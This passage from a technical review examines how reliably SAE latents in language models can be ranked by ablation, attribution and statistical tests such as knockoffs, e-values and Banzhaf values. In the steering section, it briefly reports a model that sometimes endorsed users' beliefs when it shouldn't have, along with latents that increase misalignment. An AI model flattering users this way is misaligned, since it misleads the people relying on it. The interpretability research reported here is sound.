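| Correlation with log-probability | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

In all four models, the sets selected by difference in means had larger effects than those selected by the rank test. Guo and colleagues give no interval for this gap, but the size of the activations explains it. A latent with large activations can have a large difference in means, and setting a large activation to zero changes the model more. The rank test ignores the scale of the activations, so it discards information that helps predict an ablation's effect.

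Attribution did better than both the rank test and selection by probe coefficients, which come from a regression of the output on the activations, in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did better than the difference in means in 24. These results aren't evidence against using ranks in general, because the rank test never used the ablation scores. Ranking the latents' gradient attributions within each prompt might have given sets as good as averaging them did.

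The earlier example of "In Turkey, people commonly speak" shows how much activations and effects can differ. Guo and colleagues used a feature-importance method called FDFI, which relates activations to the output while allowing for dependence between latents. FDFI selected 39 latents for naming a country's language. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Turkish" by about 5 percentage points. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised it by 0.4 points, although it changed the model's activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd. The gradient estimate predicted both results closely.

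Guo and colleagues chose this example after the main analysis, using a rule that required attribution to have done better than FDFI on the task. Over all 28 combinations, attribution beat FDFI by an average of 0.49 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 1.44, so either method could be better across tasks.

On a related prompt from the same task, "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the gradient estimates for ten latents selected by attribution added up to an increase in the probability of "Italian", but ablating all ten together lowered it from 0.622 to 0.593. Neither the ranks nor the sizes of the separate estimates would have predicted this fall.

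For reasoning features, ranks and magnitudes led to the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues mainly used the standardised difference in means (Cohen's d), and tried ROC-AUC in only one layer of Gemma-3-4B. In that layer, inserting typical tokens made 90 of the top 100 latents by Cohen's d more active, compared with 95 for ROC-AUC. For each of the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that didn't. No latent on either list passed as a feature for reasoning itself. If no single latent tracks reasoning, no selection rule can find one, so we can't use this result to judge which rule is better at finding real features.

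Changing the data altered the list much more. Ma and colleagues compared the top 100 latents from mathematics problems with those from general questions, both with written reasoning. In six comparisons across layers of two Gemma 3 models, the lists shared between 11 and 32 latents, giving Jaccard indices of 0.058 to 0.190. Two random lists of 100 from 16,384 latents would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap wasn't accidental, but most latents on each list were specific to one kind of text.

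### Selection followed by steering

Researchers can also test a list by steering with each feature on it, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did with the 100 latents they selected by magnitude from 35 pairs of completions. Subtracting attributions within each pair removes contributions that both completions share, such as those from the subject of the prompt.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the procedure with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. Selecting latents by attribution again found more that could increase or reduce the behaviour than selecting them by activation difference. The average change was also larger in both cases.

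The same latent ranked first for both misalignment and unwanted endorsement. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it makes the model write provocative and aggressive text. It also had the strongest steering effect of all the tested latents on both behaviours, with reported increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in unwanted endorsement. Because the SAE has about 2 million latents, the same one is unlikely to rank first in two separate sets of pairs by chance. A latent with unusually large or variable activations might top many lists, but that alone wouldn't make it so effective in steering.

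The other 99 places are less certain. Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't resample the pairs, so their results don't show how many of the 100 latents would reappear with 35 different pairs. They didn't try a rank-based rule either. Steering with some latents just below the cutoff would help estimate how many influential ones the list left out.

A correctly selected latent can still fail in steering, because strong steering can move the model far outside the range where a gradient estimate is accurate. Guo and colleagues took 28 groups of latents selected by FDFI and checked how often the latent with the highest absolute attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of change. The two matched in all 28 groups when the steering step was one standard deviation of the latent's score, in 16 when it was as large as the latent's maximum activation, and in five when it was five times that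 maximum. Random choice would have matched in about three. Attribution and steering used the same prompts, so the comparison tests the gradient approximation, not whether the ranking would hold on new prompts.

Some selected features have also done poorly in steering tests. Ma and colleagues amplified the three latents with the highest Cohen's d for reasoning in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, then tested the model on mathematics and science questions. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three latents. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Steering too strongly could lower accuracy even for a feature that supports reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence than the counterexamples.

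### Scores for explanations

Many researchers have one language model describe each selected feature from texts on which it fires, and have a second model rate how well the description predicts where it fires. They then use this score to decide which features to study further, which adds another ranking with its own noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested four such scores on about 250 SAE features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

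When van der Ben and colleagues drew new example texts from the same corpus, the top 10 and top 20 features changed almost completely. For three of the four scores, the overlap between draws was close to chance or below it. Two random lists of 10 from 250 features share 0.4 features on average. The fourth score did somewhat better but was unreliable under the other changes they tried. Changing only the wording of the explanation had little effect on two of the scores. In Apertus-8B, the overlap between wordings in each of these two scores' top-10 lists was more than 40 times the chance level, which is close to complete agreement.

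Average scores gave no warning of this. Across four corpora, the average of the detection score, which tests whether a model can pick out the texts that activate a feature, stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in Pythia-160M. Individual features still changed places. When only the example texts changed, stable differences between features accounted for about 18% of the variance of the detection scores in Pythia-160M and 7% in Apertus-8B. This share is the reliability $r$ of a single draw. If the errors of different draws are independent, the average of $K$ draws has a reliability of

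$$r_K = \frac{K r}{1+(K-1)r}.$$

Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would require averaging about 14 draws in Pythia-160M and 40 in Apertus-8B. For two of the other scores, the estimated reliability of a single draw was zero or slightly negative in both models. Averaging can't help with those scores because they contain no measurable stable difference between features.

These scores rate explanations, so their instability doesn't imply that ablation scores are equally unstable. Instability in both scores can affect the selection when a researcher takes the 100 latents with the largest ablation effects and studies only the 10 with the best explanation scores. Even if the list of 100 is reliable, the choice of 10 may depend mostly on which example texts the explaining model was given. It would be safer to choose the 10 by their ablation effects on new prompts and use the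 explanations only as hypotheses about what each latent represents.

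## How to test a ranking and how many prompts it needs

Suppose two neighbouring features in a list have average scores of 0.050 and 0.045, and each feature's scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. A handful of prompts is enough to show that either feature has an effect, but showing that the first has the larger effect takes hundreds. The number depends on whether the researcher scores both features on the same prompts.

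### Comparing two neighbours

If the researcher scores the two features on separate sets of $n$ prompts, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/n}$, or $0.0707/\sqrt{n}$. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once 0.005 is more than 1.96 standard errors, which requires

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{0.005}\right)^2\left(0.05^2+0.05^2\right) \approx 770$$

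prompts for each feature.

Researchers usually score all features on the same prompts. They can then subtract one score from the other on each prompt and average the differences. If the two features' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the requirement becomes

$$n \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{0.005}\right)^2\left(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\right),$$

which is about 154 for $\rho = 0.8$. A positive correlation is common on the probability scale, because every feature has a larger effect on prompts where the model is undecided. But two features that work on different kinds of prompt can have a negative correlation, and at $\rho = -0.5$ the number rises to about 1,150. In practice, nobody has to estimate $\rho$, since the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences already includes it.

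These figures assume that the observed difference is exactly 0.005. If the true difference is 0.005, the observed one will be smaller in half of all samples, and the interval will then include zero. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero, 1.96 has to become 1.96 + 0.84, which raises 770 to about 1,570 and 154 to about 314.

The number of prompts needed also grows with the inverse square of the gap. At $\rho = 0.8$, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 10 prompts, and detecting a gap of 0.001 takes about 3,800. If 100 features have scores spread evenly from 0.05 down to 0.02, neighbours differ by about 0.0003, and separating a single pair takes about 42,000 prompts. A complete ranking is therefore rarely practical, and it makes more sense to test which parts of the list are reliable.

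### Verifying the order and verifying the set

The calculation above also assumes that the researcher chose the two features before seeing their scores. In a sorted list, the scores determine which feature comes first. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, adapt a test that accounts for this. The test checks an existing ranking, whereas the r-value produces one.

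To check that the top feature really has the largest effect, we compare it with each other feature $j$. Let $x_1$ and $x_j$ be their scores, with standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_j$.

1. Suppose that the two features have the same effect. The best estimate of that effect is the weighted average $\bar\mu = (\sigma_j^2 x_1+\sigma_1^2 x_j)/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2)$.
2. Under that assumption, with the weighted average held fixed, $x_1$ has a normal distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ and variance $\bar\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^4/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2)$.
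3. The top feature had to beat every other score, so only values above $\bar\eta$ were possible, where $\bar\eta$ is the larger of $\bar\mu$ and the highest score among the remaining features.
4. The p-value is the chance of a score of at least $x_1$, given that it is above $\bar\eta$:

$$p_{1j} = \frac{1-\Phi\big((x_1-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}{1-\Phi\big((\bar\eta-\bar\mu)/\bar\sigma\big)}.$$

The top feature passes if all of its p-values are below the chosen level. When the standard errors are equal, the runner-up always gives the largest p-value, and that p-value equals the one from an ordinary two-sided test. Goldwasser and Hooker's sample-size formula for one pair is therefore the same one that gave 770. When the standard errors differ, a lower-ranked feature with a noisy score can be harder to rule out than the runner-up.

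Verifying the order means repeating this test down the list, comparing the second feature with every feature below it, then the third, and stopping at the first failure. Verifying only the set means fixing $K$ in advance and comparing each of the top $K$ features with each feature outside the set. In the following example, the scores are independent, each with a standard error of 0.004.

| Feature | Score | Gap to the next feature | p-value for that gap |
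|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.004 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.056 | 0.026 | under 0.0001 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.028 | – | – |

The order test confirms that A is first but can't separate B from C, so it stops there. The set test with $K = 3$ succeeds because B and C are both far above D and their order doesn't matter. The set is generally easier to test than the order. When standard errors are equal, the set test needs a clear gap only at the cutoff, while the order test also needs one between every pair of neighbors above it. But the set test would fail with $K = 2$, where the cutoff falls between B and C, and its guarantee no longer holds if a researcher chooses $K$ by looking for the widest gap.

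Neither test needs a correction for the number of features, because a wrong list can pass only if a comparison that should fail passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. An older method corrects for every possible pair. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require a gap of about 6.2 standard errors, which would take about ten times as many prompts.

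Goldwasser and Hooker tried their tests on estimated Shapley values for neural networks trained on five small tabular datasets, such as census and loan records. They repeated each estimate 50 times for 30 inputs per dataset, and no error rate exceeded the intended level. But the tests often verified very little. On the loan data, which have 20 features, the test at the 5% level couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

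### Sampling until the list is secure

Adding prompts until the test gives a significant result makes an ordinary p-value invalid. If two features have equal effects and a researcher tests for a difference at the 5% level after every 100 prompts, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19% by the tenth test. With no limit on the number of tests, a significant result is certain eventually.

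The first of two sampling algorithms by Goldwasser and Hooker uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test. After each batch, it calculates how much more likely the scores are if the true gap equals the observed one than if there is no gap. It accepts the comparison when this ratio reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and $\beta$ the permitted rate of misses. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 16. With equal standard errors, the gap must then be about 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.96, which takes 1.8 times as many prompts.

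But Wald's guarantee applies to a gap specified in advance, and using the observed gap instead makes the ratio larger. With unlimited testing, this version would also eventually separate two equal features. It is better to treat it as a stricter threshold for a limited number of tests.

The other algorithm uses the ordinary p-values. When the test does not separate two features, the algorithm discards their data, uses the sample-size formula to estimate how many samples they need, and scores both again. This concentrates the work on close comparisons near the top of the list. It suits exact ablations, because a researcher can rerun two features without rerunning the others. It helps little with gradient attribution, where one backward pass scores every feature.

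Discarding the old data makes each round independent of the last, but each round still adds another chance of error. With two equal features and a 5% test, the chance of a false verification is 23% after five rounds. Dividing the 5% among the rounds, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first and halving it each round after that, would fix this. In the published experiments, the algorithm's error rates never exceeded the intended level, although they reached it in several cases. Those experiments left out inputs on which the algorithm often failed to finish, which are the most likely to contain near-ties.

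In the same experiments, verifying which features were in the top five was much easier than verifying their order. With a limit of 50,000 samples, the sequential test verified the set in all ten combinations of dataset and error level, but in nine of them it rarely verified the order.

### Features scored on the same prompts

All these methods assume that the errors in different features' scores are independent, but errors in ablation scores from shared prompts are correlated. With the correlation of 0.8 from the opening example, the test is too cautious and requires 770 prompts when 154 would be enough. With a correlation of −0.5, it is too lenient, and a test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equal features about 11% of the time.

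Using the paired standard error in the formula doesn't fully solve the problem. The test treats the other features' scores as fixed, and when errors are correlated, those scores carry information about the errors in the two scores being compared. Goldwasser and Hooker describe a correlated version, but it assumes that fixing the other scores never changes which of two features has the higher expected score. They consider this assumption at least as doubtful as independence, and note that their original tests kept to the intended error rates even with an estimator that shares samples between features.

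For ablation scores, it is simpler to choose the set on one group of prompts and test it on another. This fixes the direction of each comparison in advance, so a researcher can use a one-sided paired test for every pair of a selected feature and a rejected one. The set passes if every test is significant at the 5% level, and again no correction is needed. For the opening pair, the number of prompts needed falls from 154 to about 108. If the researcher reruns only the features just below the cutoff, the test can show that the selected features outrank those, but not that they outrank the thousands further down.

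### k-stability

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how far down a list the order holds without using a significance test. They run an attribution method many times on the same input and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's scores. The distance between two features is one minus the overlap of their distributions divided by their union, a continuous version of the Jaccard index:

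$$d(p_i,p_j) = 1-\frac{\int \min\big(p_i(x),p_j(x)\big)\,dx}{\int \max\big(p_i(x),p_j(x)\big)\,dx}.$$

A ranking is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which all pairs among the top $k$ features are at least a chosen distance $l$ apart. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the overlap is $2(1-\Phi(z))$ and the union is $2\Phi(z)$, so

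$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}.$$

Means two standard deviations apart give $z = 1$ and a distance of 0.81. Even at that distance, the two features would change places in about 8% of runs if the errors are independent. A difference that is just significant at the 5% level gives a distance of 0.91.

For ablation scores, each run should use a new sample of prompts or a bootstrap sample, and $\sigma$ is then the standard error of the average score. Repeating an exact teacher-forced ablation on the same prompts gives identical scores, so every distance between features with different scores is 1 and the whole list is stable by definition. Conti and colleagues had this problem on two of their four datasets, where SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave almost the same scores every time.

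The distance also does not account for correlation between features. With 154 shared prompts and a correlation of 0.8, the opening pair is just significant in a paired test but has a distance of only 0.63. The measure is therefore conservative for features whose scores rise and fall together.

In simulations, Conti and colleagues kept the true effects between 0 and 0.4 and increased the number of features. $k$-stability fell because the effects were closer together. An SAE with thousands of latents has the same problem, so even a good scoring method may produce only a short stable list.

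### Spending prompts on the top of the list

Scoring every feature on the same number of prompts wastes most of the work on features that never come near the top. RAMPART, a method that Chen, Tang and Allen (2025), in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, developed with genetics in mind, avoids this by repeatedly halving the list. In each round, it draws many small random samples of the observations and the features, fits a model to each and ranks the features in it. It then averages each feature's ranks and drops the worse half. The number of rounds for $M$ features is

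$$T = \lfloor \log_2 M \rfloor - \lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 1.$$

For a top 100 from 16,384 latents, this gives eight rounds, with 128 latents left in the last.

Ablation needs no new models, so a researcher could keep only the halving. Scoring all 16,384 latents on 25 prompts takes about 410,000 runs. If those runs are divided equally among eight rounds, each latent gets about three prompts in the first round, and the 128 latents left in the last round get 400 each. The early rounds are risky because a latent that fires on one prompt in 20 has an 86% chance of not firing on any of three prompts, and once dropped it can't return. It would be safer to use gradient attribution on many prompts for the first few rounds and save exact ablations for the later ones.

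Chen and colleagues prove that RAMPART finds the correct top-$k$ order with high probability, given enough random samples. They object that the normality and independence Goldwasser and Hooker assume rarely hold in practice. Their proof requires neither, but it assumes no ties among the top $k$ and that when two features appear in the same small sample, the more important one ranks higher more than half the time.

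Rare features can violate this last assumption. Suppose one feature has an effect of 40 points on one prompt in ten and none on the rest, while another has an effect of 3 points on every prompt. The first has the larger average effect, 4 points against 3, but only 41% of samples of five prompts include a prompt where it acts, so it loses most comparisons. Averaging ranks over more samples of that size makes the wrong order more certain. With samples of ten prompts, the first feature wins about 65% of the time. A researcher who averages ranks over subsamples should make each subsample large enough to include rare effects.

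RAMPART doesn't certify any particular list, because the number of samples it needs depends on gaps that are unknown in advance. One could use it to choose the candidates and then verify the set on new prompts.

### Does the feature have an effect at all?

It is usually easier to show that a feature's effect differs from zero than to show that the feature belongs above its neighbour. By the same approximation as before, showing a nonzero effect for the feature with a score of 0.045 takes about five prompts, or 27 with a Bonferroni correction for 16,384 features. Both features in the opening example would pass this test with far fewer prompts than it would take to establish their order.

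When the aim is a list of features with real effects, researchers often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false entries on the list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i\,q}{m},$$

where $q$ is the permitted share. It then selects the features with the $i$ smallest p-values. With 16,384 features and $q = 0.1$, a list of 100 requires p-values below about 0.0006, a hundred times the Bonferroni limit at the same level.

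*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied the procedure to features that fire on a single vocabulary item, drawn from six models and three families of SAE. Zero-ablating these features significantly lowered the token's logit in 178 of 208 conditions, but most of these effects hardly changed what the model was likely to write. In 96 to 98% of cases, the token's rank among the model's predictions returned to within twice its original value after ablation, so a token originally ranked first would be first or second.

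A list with a low false discovery rate can also be in the wrong order. In the earlier Turkish example, Guo and colleagues selected the 39 latents by applying Benjamini–Hochberg to activation data, but ablating the 23rd-ranked latent had a larger effect than ablating the first.

#### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* controls the false discovery rate by a different route. It gives each latent a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but contains no additional information about the label. A regression then predicts the label from the latents and the copies together. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the coefficients of a latent and its copy, the statistic is $W_j = |\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$. For a latent with no association of its own, positive and negative values are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative values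 estimates the number of false entries among the strongly positive ones. The method selects every latent with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and the candidates were the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M. At $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 latents, so at most 11 candidates had a statistic at or below the negative of the threshold. Failing to select a latent isn't evidence that it carries no relevant signal, though the paper concludes that the other 75% carry none.

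The guarantee also depends on how closely the copies resemble the latents. These copies came from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations are never negative and mostly zero. The latent with the third-highest statistic was zero on 95% of inputs, but a normal copy of it would almost never be exactly zero.

The list may also depend on the random draw of the copies. *The stable false discovery rate* (2026) drew 256 sets of knockoffs for the same simulated data, with 220 observations and 24 features, eight of which had real effects. Some features were selected consistently, while others depended on the draw, and one feature with no effect was also selected often. The SAE study reports a single random seed. Most importantly, it tested latents for association with the sentiment of a review, not for ablation effects.

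#### Tests that allow repeated checking

Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests ablation effects directly and lets the researcher stop at any time. The method builds on e-values, which work like the winnings from a fair bet. A simple version starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the feature supports the output, with the scores $s_i$ on the probability scale:

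$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}s_i\right).$$

If the average effect is zero or negative, the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks it. For scores with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the capital takes about 120 prompts to reach 20. An ordinary test would need far fewer prompts, but it assumes a fixed number of prompts and approximately normal averages.

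To test many features, Khera uses a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. It remains valid however the features' scores are correlated, which helps when all features share the same prompts. Each feature in a list of $i$ must have an e-value of at least $m/(iq)$. With $m = 16{,}384$ latents and $q = 0.1$, the threshold for a list of 100 is about 1,600, which the simple bet would reach after about 300 prompts. For a list of one, the threshold is about 164,000, which would take about 490 prompts. These prompt counts include only prompts on which the latent fires, because a score of zero leaves the capital unchanged.

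*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same idea to build intervals that remain valid even if they are checked after every prompt. In one experiment, circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96 to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovered at least 90% took 102 prompts with betting intervals and 1,875 with intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible scores.

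The choice of method matters even more for close comparisons. The difference between two ablation scores can range from −1 to 1 or beyond, although it usually varies far less. Even if the range is only −1 to 1 and the results are checked only once, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 295,000 prompts to separate the opening pair, while the paired normal test would require 154. Asiaee also recommends paired comparisons. When two compressed versions of an image classifier differed by 0.033 in how faithfully they matched the original, the margin of error was 0.067 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.016 with betting, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

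Anytime-valid intervals don't remove the need to correct for selection. For scans of many components, Asiaee suggests a Bonferroni correction.

### Scores that keep their order under noise

Another approach is to change the score so that noise is less likely to reorder the features. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied this for the value of training examples. Let $U(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the $n$ examples in $N$. Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same subset give different accuracies. The leave-one-out value of example $i$ has the same form as an ordinary ablation score:

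$$\phi_{\text{loo}}(i) = U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The Banzhaf value averages the effect of adding $i$ to every subset of the other examples:

$$\phi_{\text{banz}}(i) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value also averages over subsets, but it gives every subset size the same total weight. There are few very small and very large subsets, so each one counts much more than a medium-sized subset.

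To compare these values, Wang and Jia define a safety margin. They consider pairs of examples in which $i$ is better than $j$ by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. The safety margin is the smallest total change in $U$ that can reverse the order of such a pair, where the total is the square root of the summed squared changes over all subsets. Up to a common constant, the margins are

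$$\text{leave-one-out: } \tau, \qquad \text{Shapley: } \frac{\tau\,(n-1)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}}, \qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \tau\,2^{n/2-1}.$$

With ten examples, the Shapley margin is 5.8 times the leave-one-out margin, and the Banzhaf margin is 16 times as large. With 20 examples, the ratios are 13 and 512. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin among all semivalues, a family of weighted averages over subsets that includes all three. A small change does the most damage where the weights are largest, so the Banzhaf value's equal weights leave no subset especially vulnerable. A leave-one-out comparison of two examples depends on only two subsets, and errors in those two can reverse it.

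This exponential advantage applies to the worst case. If every subset has a random error of similar size, the total error also grows as $2^{n/2}$, which cancels the growth of the Banzhaf margin. The Banzhaf value then tolerates an error in each subset of up to a fixed fraction of $\tau$, regardless of the number of examples.

The methods still differed greatly in practice. Wang and Jia valued 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random choices made during training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. But the more stable order wasn't always more useful. When they used the values to find mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf did better than Shapley in eight, worse in four and equally well in one.

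The choice of output measure can also change the ranking. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compared rankings based on accuracy with rankings based on the F1 score, another measure of classification performance. On seven of eight datasets, the two rankings agreed more closely when computed from Banzhaf values than from Shapley values. On Titanic passenger data, Kendall's rank correlation between them was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley. On the eighth dataset, it was 0.40 for Banzhaf and 0.67 for Shapley.

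Calculating a Banzhaf value exactly takes $2^n$ measurements, but random subsets give a good estimate. The estimate for each example is the average accuracy of the subsets with it minus the average accuracy of those without it, so every measurement contributes to every estimate. The same calculation works for features if $U(S)$ is the model's output with only the features in $S$ active. It would help most when the output comes from sampled completions, since each completion would then contribute to all the scores. With teacher-forced probabilities, $U(S)$ has no random error on a given prompt, and the remaining variation between prompts affects many subsets in similar ways.

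A feature's Banzhaf value also measures something different from its ablation score. A random subset leaves out about half of all features, which may damage a language model so badly that the results reveal little about its normal behaviour. Removing a smaller share, such as the 5% that Shah and colleagues used, keeps the model closer to normal, but the subsets are then no longer weighted equally, and equal weights give the largest safety margin.
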